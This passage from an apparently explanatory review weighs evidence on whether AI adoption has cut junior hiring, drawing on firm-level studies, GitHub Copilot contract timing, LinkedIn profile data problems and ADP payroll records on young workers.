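log *E*(*i*,*s*,*t*) = *b*(*t*) × *A*(*i*) × *J*(*s*) + *k* × *A*(*i*) × *J*(*s*) + *F*(*i*,*t*) + *G*(*p*,*s*,*t*) + error.

*E* is the number of people that firm *i* employs at seniority *s* in quarter *t*. *A* is 1 for adopters and 0 for other firms, *J* is 1 for juniors and 0 for seniors, and *p* is the firm's industry. The terms on the right do the following:

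- *F* takes a separate value for every firm in every quarter. It removes any change that affects a firm's juniors and seniors by the same percentage, such as a lost contract.
- *G* takes a separate value for each seniority group in each industry and quarter. It removes changes that affect juniors throughout an industry, for example if banks in general cut their graduate programmes.
- *k* removes the permanent difference in staffing between adopters, which have relatively few juniors, and other firms.
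- *b*(*t*) is the result: the extra change in junior employment at adopters by quarter *t*.

Suppose a firm that adopts AI goes from 40 juniors and 60 seniors to 32 juniors and 54 seniors. Its senior staff fell by 10 percent, and a cut of the same percentage would have left 36 juniors. *F* removes the fall from 40 to 36, so only the further fall from 36 to 32, or 11 percent, can count towards *b*(*t*).

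The estimates of *b*(*t*) were close to zero from 2018 to 2022, except for a brief dip in early 2021, when adopters were quickly expanding their senior staff. They then fell to about −9 percent after six quarters.

These controls don't remove the effect of a shock that hits juniors at adopters but not juniors elsewhere in the same industry. The industries are broad. "Information", for example, includes film studios and broadcasters as well as software companies. If software companies stopped recruiting trainees after the pandemic boom, and were more likely than the others to advertise for AI staff, *b*(*t*) would fall even if AI had no effect.

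Hosseini and Lichtinger also split each firm's jobs by AI exposure. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7 percent in highly exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones, again measured against other firms. Senior employment in the exposed occupations kept growing. AI replacing juniors would produce this pattern, but a slump in junior software hiring could produce a similar one, because software jobs are among the most exposed.

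The paper's last comparison measures time from each firm's first ad for AI staff instead of from ChatGPT's release. Junior employment showed no unusual trend in the eight quarters before the ad. It began to fall about two quarters after the ad and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. An event that hit all firms in early 2023 would be less likely to produce this result, because firms placed their first ads at different times. But the date of an ad is only a rough guide to when a firm started using AI.

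### Fewer hires and fewer routine tasks

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI fell mostly because they hired less. After 2022, they hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms. Their junior departures also fell, by 1.1 a quarter, so layoffs don't explain the decline. Promotions out of junior jobs rose only slightly.

Adopters hire about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so a drop of 4 is about 27 percent of their junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger overstate the drop as about 80 percent because they divide 4.0 by 5.06, which appears to be the average for all firms, most of them small.

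Even that number may be too high, because the researchers measured the change in the number of hires, not the percentage change. If adopters normally hire 15 juniors a quarter and other firms hire 4, a weak economy that cuts hiring by 25 percent at both would reduce it by 3.75 at adopters and 1 at other firms. The estimate would then be −2.75 even though AI had no effect. The employment results don't have this problem because they are in percentages.

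Adopters' total job ads also fell relative to those of other firms from early 2023. This suggests that adopters wanted fewer workers, rather than that they had trouble finding them, but the count includes senior jobs as well as junior ones.

Junior hiring can slow even though experiments generally find that AI helps beginners more than experts at the same task. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which juniors and seniors do different tasks. AI can take over some junior tasks completely and reduce the number of juniors needed for the rest. If ten juniors each check 10 contracts a week and AI raises this to 12.5, eight juniors can check the same 100 contracts. Juniors gain only if AI lets them take on work that seniors used to do, or if the firm grows.

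To test the model, they used a language model to identify the O\*NET tasks in 355,013 ads from 1,000 firms. After ChatGPT's release, tasks more exposed to AI became less common in junior ads at adopters, compared with other firms. The gap between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 percent. They found no such decline in senior ads, and no sign that senior tasks were moving into junior ads.

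The evidence on tasks is only suggestive, because for juniors alone, chance would produce a result at least this large about 6 to 8 percent of the time. Anthropic's usage data point the same way. People hand the task over to Claude in more than half of conversations about typically junior occupations, compared with about 40 percent of those about senior ones.

### Hiring less in anticipation

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI started falling within months of ChatGPT's release, which is surprisingly fast for automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that these firms stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later. Their junior staff would then shrink through normal departures, without layoffs.

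Some evidence supports this explanation. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors began to rise in late 2022 and had tripled by the second quarter of 2023, and several large companies said publicly that they were changing their hiring because of AI. But Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they can't test the explanation directly. Firms that overhired during the pandemic would also cut hiring before resorting to layoffs. If firms did overestimate AI, junior hiring could recover.

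The timing is also a problem, because junior employment at adopters as a group started falling in the first quarter of 2023, when few of them had advertised for AI staff. Only about 30 firms a month placed their first such ad before 2023, so roughly 500 of the 10,433 adopters had done so by the end of 2022. Firms that advertised in 2024 don't appear to have cut back in anticipation, since the comparison by ad date shows no fall in junior employment before the first ad.

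Both results could be right if the earliest adopters caused the initial decline, but their cuts would have to be deep. If a tenth of the adopters caused a 2 percent fall in junior employment across the whole group, junior employment at those firms must have dropped by about 20 percent.

### Firms that use AI without advertising for it

Many of the firms that count as non-adopters in this study probably use AI. In a survey of executives, the Atlanta Fed (2026) found that 78 percent of US firms do. Even the Census Bureau's figure of about 20 percent is more than five times the 3.7 percent that Hosseini and Lichtinger identified as adopters. Their method is also more likely to identify large adopters than small ones, since a firm with 1,000 job ads has many more chances to mention an AI project than a firm with ten.

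These hidden adopters make the measured effect too small only if informal use of AI also reduces junior employment, and it may not. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers can use AI at firms that haven't adopted it, and that firms can adopt AI without their workers using it. Employment tended to fall where firms had built AI into their business functions or invested in it. Once the researchers accounted for this, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to a fall in employment. Only 2 percent of firms reported reducing employment because of AI, although a firm that hires fewer graduates might not report that as a reduction.

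*Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) compared UK firms between 2021 and 2025 by how exposed their jobs were to AI, which avoids having to identify adopters. Employment fell at highly exposed firms, mainly in junior positions. Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that the research also looks at occupations.

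The UK result agrees with the US one, and it doesn't depend on which firms chose to advertise for AI staff. But a firm can be exposed to AI without using it, and highly exposed firms may also have been more affected by the technology slump or by remote work. The same confounder could therefore affect both studies.

### Heavy spenders that hire more juniors

Kharazian and colleagues identified adopters from the payments of 21,559 US firms that use Ramp, the expense-management company where two of the three researchers work. A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers then divided adopters by their AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third spent about $34 per employee a month, and the rest about $3.

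They compared each group with firms that would later adopt AI and spend at a similar level but had not yet started. Average changes over the first two years after adoption were:

| | Top third by spending | Other adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Entry-level employment | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |
| Entry-level share of staff | +1.1 points | −0.5 points |

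The lower-spending two-thirds of adopters didn't grow more than the comparison firms. SIEPR attributes the 10 percent growth to adopters in general, though it adds that the biggest spenders drove it.

The top third are much smaller than the adopters in the other study, with an average of 27 employees compared with 546, and many are young technology companies. Their growth was statistically significant only in the information sector. A start-up that has just raised money may buy AI tools and hire graduates at the same time, without one causing the other. Kharazian told Fortune (2026) that many of these firms were already growing fast, but grew even faster after adopting AI.

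Growth may also put some firms in the top group for AI spending, because the researchers divided spending by the number of employees in the month before adoption. Suppose two firms start with 20 employees each and pay $30 a month per person for AI. One stays at 20, so its measured spending is $30 per employee. The other quickly grows to 30 employees and pays $900 a month, which is $45 for each of the original 20.

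The comparison with later adopters reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. Employment in the top group already differed significantly from that in the comparison firms in three of the 11 months checked before adoption, while chance alone would produce about one such month at most. The estimated gain also grew to about 32 percent after 18 months, which seems too large to be the effect of tools that initially cost $34 a month per employee.

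The lower-spending adopters are more like those that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, with 193 employees on average, and the two results don't clearly conflict. If junior employment started falling after two quarters and was down 8 percent after eight, the average fall over the two years would be about 3 percent. The margin of error around Kharazian and colleagues' estimate of −1.7 percent runs from roughly −5 to +2 percent, which includes a fall of that size. The slight drop in the entry-level share at the lower-spending adopters also fits Hosseini and Lichtinger's result.

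### Comparing firms by contract dates

The ideal test would assign AI to firms at random. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, came closer to this by using the dates of software contracts. They studied 5,414 large companies that already used GitHub, a platform for storing and managing code, before GitHub launched its AI assistant Copilot for businesses in January 2023. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon.

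Raymond and Dillon compared companies that had reached their GitHub contract review with companies that hadn't. Buying new software at a large company requires approval from lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department. These people already meet to review the GitHub contract, which makes it an easy time to add Copilot. The companies had set their review dates before Copilot existed, so a company with a review in February 2023 didn't choose to adopt AI earlier than one with a review in November.

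They also tried the usual comparisons on the same companies, using profile data from Revelio Labs:

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical employment |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after each company adopted Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
| Adopters and companies that never adopted, before and after ChatGPT | −10.1% | +6.7% |
| Companies that adopted because of a review, after one year | −29% | No clear change |

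The first two rows could support opposite conclusions, that adopters hire less or that they employ more people, but both patterns began before Copilot. Adopters hired heavily in 2021 and slowed during 2022. Their later hiring looked low compared with the boom, while their employment looked high because most of the people hired in the boom stayed. For example, a company that hires 150 people and loses 80 one year, then hires 100 and loses 80 the next, has cut hiring by a third but is still growing.

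This problem may affect both of the earlier studies. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no relative rise in junior employment at adopters before 2023, which makes a simple boom and bust less likely in their data. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected changes in interest rates between 2015 and 2021. But interest rates never rose as sharply in those years as in 2022 and 2023.

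In Raymond and Dillon's comparison, companies' technical hiring a year after a review was 7.6 percent lower than at companies still waiting for theirs. Reviews raised the share of companies using Copilot by only about 20 percentage points, so the effect on companies that adopted it because of a review must have been several times larger. The researchers estimate it at 29 percent. Budget cuts that coincided with the reviews are unlikely to explain the drop, because reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and later reviews had no effect on the hiring of non-technical staff such as accountants.

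The fall was concentrated in junior jobs that consist mostly of writing code. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, but hiring of experienced software engineers and of engineers who look after systems and infrastructure didn't clearly fall. Departures didn't rise. Companies also became more selective about experienced software engineers. Those they hired had about 1.3 more years since their first degree and were more likely to have a graduate degree.

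This is the best evidence that adopting AI reduces junior hiring, but the 40 percent estimate is uncertain. The measured difference in junior software hiring between companies that had reached their review and those that hadn't was only about 10 percent, and scaling it up to 40 percent also scales up any error. The result applies only to companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, not to those that rushed to buy it or never wanted it. The data end in mid-2025, when Copilot mainly completed code and answered questions, so they don't show the effect of newer tools that carry out whole programming tasks.

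### From individual firms to the whole economy

Juniors whom adopters don't hire may find work at other firms, so a 9 percent gap between adopters and non-adopters doesn't mean that the economy has lost 9 percent of its junior jobs.

Total junior employment could also fall by more than the gap suggests. If firms that haven't adopted AI stop hiring juniors because they expect to adopt it soon, or because they lose business to adopters, junior employment falls in both groups, and comparing the groups does not measure the decline they share.

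Raymond and Dillon estimated how much of the slowdown in technical hiring at the companies they studied was due to Copilot. Average hiring fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. Copilot accounts for 19 percent of that fall if it affected only the companies that adopted it because of a review, and 51 percent if it affected every adopter equally. Even at the higher estimate, about half of the slowdown had other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

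## How far can LinkedIn profiles be trusted?

LinkedIn profiles are reliable enough to compare firms over the same period. They are less reliable for counting junior workers, because the number of juniors in the data can fall if young people join LinkedIn later, update their profiles more slowly or change their job titles. Most studies of profiles use data from Revelio Labs, so a mistake in its processing could affect several of them in the same way.

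### Who is missing

About a third of the US workforce is missing from Revelio Labs' sample. The company says its profiles include too few blue-collar workers, people at small companies and people in rural areas. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared their sample with official figures and found that it had too many managers and people in finance, computing and the media, and too few people in transport, food service, factory production and office administration. The missing office staff matter most, because many clerical jobs are highly exposed to AI. If firms used AI mainly to replace junior clerks, profile data would miss much of the effect.

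Most people on LinkedIn are graduates. Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, studied 29.4 million US profiles with at least 100 connections. Among people whose education they could identify, 93 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and only 2 percent had stopped at high school. They couldn't identify the education of 28 percent of the people in the sample, who probably include many non-graduates. The mix of degrees is also unrepresentative. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* compared Revelio's data with a US government survey of graduates and found that Revelio had too many people with degrees in business and communications, and too few with degrees in engineering and education.

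Raymond and Dillon note that online profiles over-represent younger workers, but the profiles may still cover beginners poorly. A graduate who never found a first job has no job to list, and one who works in a café may leave that job out. At the senior end, Lightcast's *Self-Reported Nature of Profile Data* warns that profiles may include too many people who call themselves chief executive or owner.

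### Removing fakes and duplicates

Revelio looks for signs of fake accounts, such as few connections, short jobs, frequent job changes and long inactivity. Many real people in their first years of work show the same signs. Revelio judges the number of connections relative to a person's seniority, which should help, but the filter could still remove more juniors than seniors. To find duplicates, Revelio groups profiles with similar names, education and work histories, then merges those that match closely. Matching is harder when someone opened one account as a student and another after graduating, because the first may be almost empty.

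Revelio's monthly employment statistics also exclude interns, freelancers, full-time students and anyone at a company with fewer than five profiles. The data it supplies to researchers include interns, at the lowest seniority level. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that "intern" was one of the most common words in junior job titles and became more common after 2023. Revelio's monthly statistics and a paper based on its data can therefore count different groups of juniors.

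### Moves that people haven't reported yet

Suppose firms hire 100 juniors and 100 seniors in the same quarter. Three months later, 60 of the juniors and 80 of the seniors have added the new job to their profiles. The junior share of hires then appears to be about 43 percent (60 of 140), when it is really 50 percent.

Revelio corrects for this reporting lag by comparing old snapshots of a company's workforce with later ones. If earlier snapshots had captured only 60 percent of junior hires by this point, dividing the 60 reported hires by 0.6 gives the correct total of 100. But the result depends on whether the correction treats juniors and seniors separately, and on whether people still report their moves as quickly as before:

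| | Junior hires | Senior hires | Junior share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Reported so far | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Corrected with past rates of 60% and 80% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Corrected with a single past rate of 70% | 86 | 114 | 43% |
| Corrected with past rates of 60% and 80%, but only 50% of juniors have reported this time | 83 | 100 | 45% |

Correcting for the reporting lag with a single rate for everyone gives the right total but leaves the junior share unchanged. This may be a problem, because Revelio says the lag varies with attributes such as job function, location, company size and industry, but doesn't mention seniority. If juniors report new jobs faster than seniors, the error hides a fall in junior hiring instead of exaggerating it.

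Even separate rates fail when people change their habits, as in the last row. In a weak job market, for example, new recruits might wait until they feel secure before announcing a job. Laid-off workers may leave their old job on their profile until they find another. If that takes eight months instead of three, the data will overstate employment for longer than the model allows for. Revelio can adjust for known layoffs, but it is unlikely to notice when a firm quietly ends a few graduate contracts.

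As with job ads, a constant error doesn't distort the trend. If the reporting rates stay at 60 and 80 percent, a researcher who always takes the data after three months will get a share of 43 percent every year unless hiring changes. The safest solution is to wait for late updates, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did.

### Reweighting to the national workforce

Revelio then gives more weight to profiles from the kinds of workers who are underrepresented on LinkedIn. If a quarter of nurses in Vermont have a profile, each profile counts as four nurses. Two sets of weights use official employment figures, one to adjust for occupation and location and the other for occupation and industry. A third set adjusts each company's total to match outside sources, such as the annual reports listed companies file with the US financial regulator.

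None of the weights Revelio describes adjusts for age or seniority, so they can't correct for juniors being underrepresented within an occupation or a company. They can even make up for missing juniors by overcounting seniors. For example, a company might have 100 junior and 100 senior employees, of whom 50 juniors and 80 seniors have profiles. Its annual report gives a total of 200, so Revelio would multiply the 130 profiles by about 1.54, which produces 77 juniors and 123 seniors. If the number of juniors with profiles later fell to 40, the multiplier would rise to 1.67, and the company would appear to have 67 juniors and 133 seniors. Junior employment would seem to have fallen by 13 percent and senior employment to have risen by 8 percent, even if the company still had 100 of each.

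### Assigning occupation and seniority

Revelio assigns an occupation by removing words such as "senior" from the job title, then comparing the title, job description, skills and career history with the occupations in O\*NET. Beginners have little career history, so their assigned occupation depends more on the title and is probably wrong more often. These errors put some exposed jobs in the unexposed group and vice versa, which makes any real gap between the groups look smaller.

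The job categories also change. Revelio Labs' methods page used to describe 1,500 of them and now describes 17,000. This shouldn't matter within a single download, but it makes it risky to compare data downloaded in different years.

Seniority is harder to interpret, because Revelio's score combines the job with the person's work history and age. Two people with the same job can have different levels if one is 23 and the other is 45. If a firm hires the older person instead of the younger one, its junior count may fall even though the job hasn't changed. That is a loss for young people, but it doesn't mean that AI has taken over the work. Revelio also uses the seniority level to estimate salaries, so a wrong level affects its pay figures too.

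The juniors in these data are often not beginners. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, they had started their first listed job roughly ten years earlier on average. This average rose by about 2.8 years between early 2020 and early 2025, as did the average for seniors. The US workforce as a whole doesn't age that fast. Existing LinkedIn users probably grew older while too few new workers joined the site to offset this. If so, the total number of juniors on LinkedIn could stagnate or fall even if firms hired as many as before. The rise was almost the same at adopters and other firms, however, so it hardly distorts the comparison between them.

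### Editing old jobs

People can also change a job's description long after leaving it. Bloom and colleagues, two of whom work at Revelio, measured how often this happens. They reconstructed the profiles month by month, using full copies from September 2022 and January 2026 and Revelio's records of the changes it had detected since August 2020.

The researchers counted an edit only if it changed the title or description of a job that had ended at least 60 days earlier, because an edit to a current job may reflect new duties. Revelio doesn't visit profiles every day, so they dated each edit to the midpoint between the last visit before the change and the first one after it. They dropped the 9.7 percent of edits where those two visits were more than four months apart.

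Among established US users, 19.7 percent had edited a past job at least once. The abstract of the July 2026 paper gives 19.2 percent, probably left over from an earlier draft, but the paper's main text and results table give 19.7, as does the abstract by Bloom and colleagues on the National Bureau of Economic Research website. The true share is somewhat higher than either figure because nobody can see edits made before August 2020.

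The median edit came more than four years after the person had left the job. Some groups edited far more than others:

| | Share who edited a past job |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 38.1% |
| 60 or over | 9.8% |
| Master of Business Administration (MBA) | 29.3% |
| Bachelor's degree | 23.8% |
| High school only | 18.6% |
| AI product managers | 70.6% |
| Dental surgeons | 2.4% |

In technology and information, the share of people who rewrote their past was nearly one in three. It was also almost three times as high among people with over 500 connections as among those with 100 to 200. Researchers often keep only well-connected profiles to avoid fakes, but this raises the proportion of people in their sample who rewrite their past.

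People mostly edit the past jobs on their profiles when they want a new one. Among workers who changed employers, 1.1 percent edited a past job in a typical month a year before the move, compared with 2.4 percent around the time of the move. The rate fell back within about three months. Bloom and colleagues therefore treat the edits as evidence of what workers think employers want. Additions of "AI", "artificial intelligence", "GPT" or "LLM" to past jobs were fairly flat until late 2022, then rose more than sixfold after ChatGPT appeared, but have declined in recent months. Over the same years, workers gradually stopped adding terms about remote work.

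These edits make AI seem to have spread earlier than it did. Someone who left a marketing job in 2022 might add in 2025 that the job involved AI, and anyone who downloads the profile in 2026 will count that as AI use in 2022. Bloom and colleagues compared descriptions of 2022 jobs recorded at the time with those on profiles in 2026, and found that the later descriptions overstated the share of jobs mentioning AI by around 30 percent.

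Chatbots write some of the new text. Words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "showcase", appeared in about 0.3 percent of edits to past jobs before ChatGPT and in roughly 3 percent by August 2023. Chatbot drafts could introduce duties and skills that the person never had, which might affect the occupation that Revelio assigns.

Technical errors can look like edits too. In June and July 2024, Revelio's program often saved only the first few words of a description, up to the "See More" button, so terms of all kinds seemed to disappear from profiles and then return. Bloom and colleagues replaced the data for those two months with a straight line between May and August.

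### Do the edits undermine the evidence on AI adopters?

Hosseini and Lichtinger identified AI adopters from job ads, which workers can't edit, and used profiles only to check the result. They found that mentions of AI in the job descriptions on profiles rose much more at adopters than at other firms. But they used later downloads of the profiles, so workers may have added some of those mentions after leaving the job.

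The additions could make the rise at adopters look smaller or larger than it was. Suppose that 2 percent of descriptions of 2022 jobs and 5 percent of descriptions of 2024 jobs originally mentioned AI, a rise of 3 points. If later edits increase the first figure by 30 percent and the second by 5 percent, the researcher sees 2.6 and 5.25 percent, a rise of 2.65 points. If the edits instead increase the second figure by 20 percent, to 6 percent, the rise is 3.4 points. People have had longer to add AI to the descriptions of older jobs, but they may think the claim is more believable for recent ones.

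Edits can also widen the gap between adopters and other firms, because they are most common in the information sector, which includes about a quarter of adopters but only 6 percent of other firms. But edits are unlikely to explain the whole rise. The share at adopters rose from 2.9 percent to about 6.4 percent, so edits would have had to more than double the original share for late 2024. The overstatement Bloom and colleagues found for 2022 was far smaller, although they searched for fewer terms.

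The check has other weaknesses. Only about 42 percent of positions have any description, and current employees can exaggerate their use of AI as easily as former ones. The list of terms also includes older technologies such as machine learning and computer vision, which is partly why adopters had a share of 2.9 percent in early 2021. The check shows that workers at adopters mention AI more, which makes it more likely, but not certain, that they use it more.

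Edits are a bigger concern for another test. In it, Hosseini and Lichtinger also counted a firm as an adopter if at least one worker's job description showed that the worker had built generative AI into the firm's work. This nearly quadrupled the number of adopters, to 38,441. A single former employee who embellished an old job could put a firm in this group. If many of the extra firms were false adopters, the estimated fall in junior employment should have shrunk, but it stayed close to 9 percent. This may be because the extra firms really use AI, or because they share another trait with the original adopters, such as a large technology staff.

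### How well the data match outside sources

Revelio's estimates of total employment follow official figures fairly closely. It reports two different correlations, 0.74 and 0.80, between its monthly changes and those in the government's survey of employers, compared with 0.70 for ADP's payroll figures. Its revisions are about half the size of the government's. However, these checks don't separate juniors from seniors. Revelio's hiring and departure rates are also consistently lower than the official ones, partly because profiles miss many seasonal and short-term jobs, which are common among young people.

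Raymond and Dillon compared Revelio's headcounts, company by company, with those in annual reports, which 19 percent of their firms file. The correlation was 0.76 for headcount and 0.58 for yearly changes, so the two sets of yearly changes share only about a third of their variation. Part of the difference comes from definitions, since profiles can include contractors. The test is also not fully independent, because Revelio uses such filings to calibrate its figures. A better test is the number of GitHub licences each company bought, which had a correlation of 0.68 with its number of software engineers on Revelio.

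Hosseini and Lichtinger asked whether the make-up of the sample had changed, since a constant imbalance would not distort their results. They compared it with three official sources every quarter from early 2021 to early 2025:

| Official source | What they compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages | Each industry's share of jobs | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics | Each occupation's share of jobs | 0.37 to 0.41 |
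| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | How juniors (official data: under 30) are spread across sectors | About 0.44 |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | How seniors (official data: 30 or over) are spread across sectors | About 0.60 |

The match is poor for occupations and for juniors, but it didn't noticeably change when ChatGPT appeared. This is reassuring about the mix of industries and occupations, but less so about the number of juniors, because the age comparison uses only their distribution across sectors. If LinkedIn's coverage of young workers fell from 60 to 50 percent in every sector, the number of juniors in the data would fall by a sixth, but their distribution and the correlation would stay the same. A fall in coverage of juniors would distort the comparison between adopters and other firms only if it were larger at adopters.

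### Have the seniority labels drifted?

Junior employment at adopters could also seem to fall if these firms gave junior staff more senior titles. To test this, Hosseini and Lichtinger tracked the share of senior positions with words such as "manager", "lead" or "senior" in the title, the share of junior positions with words such as "assistant" or "coordinator", and the average experience of each group. Among juniors at adopters, neither titles nor experience showed a clear change relative to other firms. Among seniors at adopters, the share with a senior word in the title rose by about 0.3 percentage points relative to other firms, from a base of roughly 70 percent, and average experience fell by about 0.04 years.

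Hosseini and Lichtinger consider these changes too small to matter, but relabelling a few jobs can have a large effect on the ratio of juniors to seniors. If an adopter with 41 juniors and 59 seniors, the average proportions in their sample, gave two of the juniors senior titles, it would have 39 juniors and 61 seniors. The ratio would fall by 8 percent, nearly as much as the 9 percent they found. The share of seniors with a senior word in the title would rise by only about 1 percentage point. Since juniors have about three years less experience than seniors, the average experience of seniors would fall by only about 0.1 years.

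The measured changes are 30 to 40 percent of those amounts. Relabelling could therefore account for perhaps a third of the relative fall in junior employment, but probably not most of it. This estimate would be too low if the relabelled juniors were unusually experienced and their new titles, such as "analyst", contained no word indicating seniority. It would be too high if the small changes among seniors had another cause, such as adopters hiring slightly younger managers.

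## What do US payroll records show about young workers?

ADP's payroll records show that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen in occupations exposed to AI and risen in others. By June 2026 the gap had reached 19 percent. But adjusting for education cuts the gap by about half, and a national survey shows a much smaller gap for the two years when the sources can be compared.

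### The sample

ADP runs payrolls for firms that employ over 26 million people in the US, or roughly one worker in six according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues use part of these records to follow 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month, at a fixed set of firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Without a fixed set of firms, employment would seem to rise whenever ADP gained a client.

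The November 2025 version of the study, whose sample was about the same size, included 250,000 to 350,000 workers aged 22 to 25 each month. The government's monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 software developers of that age. Its estimates for such small groups often rise or fall by 20 percent or more from month to month.

The researchers ranked occupations by the beta exposure score and divided them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes accountants, customer service representatives and software developers, and the next includes lawyers, graphic designers and many kinds of manager. Cleaners, home health aides and warehouse labourers are in the least exposed fifth.

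### How the 19 percent is calculated

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other occupations (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

Total employment in this age group fell by 1.9 percent, not 19 percent. Exposed occupations had about 57 percent of the group's workers in November 2022, so the 11 percent fall in those occupations took about 6 points off the group's total employment. Growth in other occupations made up for most of that. Among workers of all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent overall and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no evidence of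 widespread job loss.

The gap also widens if young people who can't find exposed jobs take less exposed ones, because they then add to the comparison group.

The decline continued in July, though perhaps more slowly. ADP Research reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*, reports that it was 3 percent lower in July, the 34th month in a row of year-over-year decline.

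### Why earlier versions gave 13 and 16 percent

By the study's current method, the gap grew by 4 points in 11 months, from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a relative decline of 13 percent, and the November version reported 16 percent, but those figures came from a different method and aren't directly comparable with the new 19 percent.

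The earlier method compared young workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. Suppose a consultancy employs 80 young people in exposed jobs and 20 in other jobs, while a builder employs 20 in exposed jobs and 80 in others. The consultancy loses a large client and cuts both groups by 10 percent, to 72 and 18. The builder does well and expands both by 10 percent, to 22 and 88. Across the two firms, the number of young people in exposed jobs falls from 100 to 94 and the number in other jobs rises from 100 to 106, a gap of 11 percent by the current method. The earlier method gives a gap of zero, because each firm changed both groups by the same percentage.

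The within-firm result is weaker in the latest data. The August 2025 version found that employment in the most exposed fifth had fallen by about 11 percent relative to the least exposed fifth. (The published percentages were slightly too high, probably because of how the researchers converted them from logarithms. The 16 percent in the November version should be about 14.) With the same rules for selecting firms, the data to June 2026 show a fall of only about 5 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The fall for the second most exposed fifth is about 12 percent, which is slightly more than before and statistically significant. When smaller firms are included, the falls are about 7 and 11 percent, both significant.

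Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that these estimates are sensitive to two data improvements. They now match job codes to exposure scores more accurately, and they fill in many workers' missing occupations instead of dropping those workers.

The weaker result suggests that much of the 19 percent comes from differences between firms. AI could still be responsible, for example if it leads a call-centre company to shrink as a whole. But firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs may have done badly for other reasons, and the new headline figure doesn't adjust for this.

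### Older workers

Employment grew in every age group over 25, by as much as 11 percent among workers aged 35 to 40. Workers aged 35 to 49 gained about as many jobs in occupations exposed to AI as in other occupations. A collapse in demand for accounting or software should have hurt experienced accountants and developers too, although firms may stop hiring beginners before they cut experienced staff.

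Employers haven't turned away from young people in general either. AI can do little of the physical and personal work of home health aides, and their employment has grown more at ages 22 to 25 than at any other age. This finding comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the study every month.

### Fewer hires, not more departures

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when a firm's payroll includes someone who wasn't on it the month before, and a departure when someone disappears from it. They total each over a year and divide by the number of workers at the start of that year.

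Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022, at all ages and in occupations both more and less exposed to AI. Among young workers, the hiring rate fell further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth as in the least exposed. If firms were dismissing young staff because of AI, the departure rate should have fallen less in the most exposed fifth, or risen. Firms also adjusted hiring much more than base pay.

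A general slowdown in hiring could produce some of this gap without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people start them at 22 or later, while people in less exposed jobs have often worked since they were 18. Suppose there are 100 accountants and 100 warehouse workers aged 22 to 25, and 25 in each group turn 26 every year. To keep each group at 100, firms hire 25 graduates as accountants but only 10 new warehouse workers, because 15 existing warehouse workers turn 22. If all firms cut hiring by 40 percent, the number of young accountants falls to 90 in the first year, but the number of young warehouse workers falls only to 96.

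Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. Both results make it less likely that the age at which people start work explains the whole gap, although the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds is smaller and its numbers fluctuate more.

### Replacing work or assisting with it

Young workers' employment fared worst in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI. The distinction between automation and assistance comes from Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude. Asking Claude to format a document counts as automation, because it does the task with little input. Asking it to explain a topic, check a database query or develop a marketing plan over several rounds counts as assistance.

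The researchers estimated how employment growth in each age group varied with automation, assistance and the overall use of Claude in an occupation. Where automation was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between occupations), employment grew 9.8 points less among workers aged 22 to 25. The difference was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30 and less than 2 points for every older group. More assistance was associated with 2.4 points more growth at ages 41 to 49, but had no clear link with young workers' employment.

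Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence of how AI affects employment. Higher interest rates, for example, seem unlikely to reduce young people's jobs mainly in occupations whose tasks Claude users delegate. But the usage data date from 2025 and 2026, after most of the decline, so the decline could partly have caused the delegation. A firm that has stopped recruiting trainees for other reasons may give the routine tasks they would have done to a chatbot.

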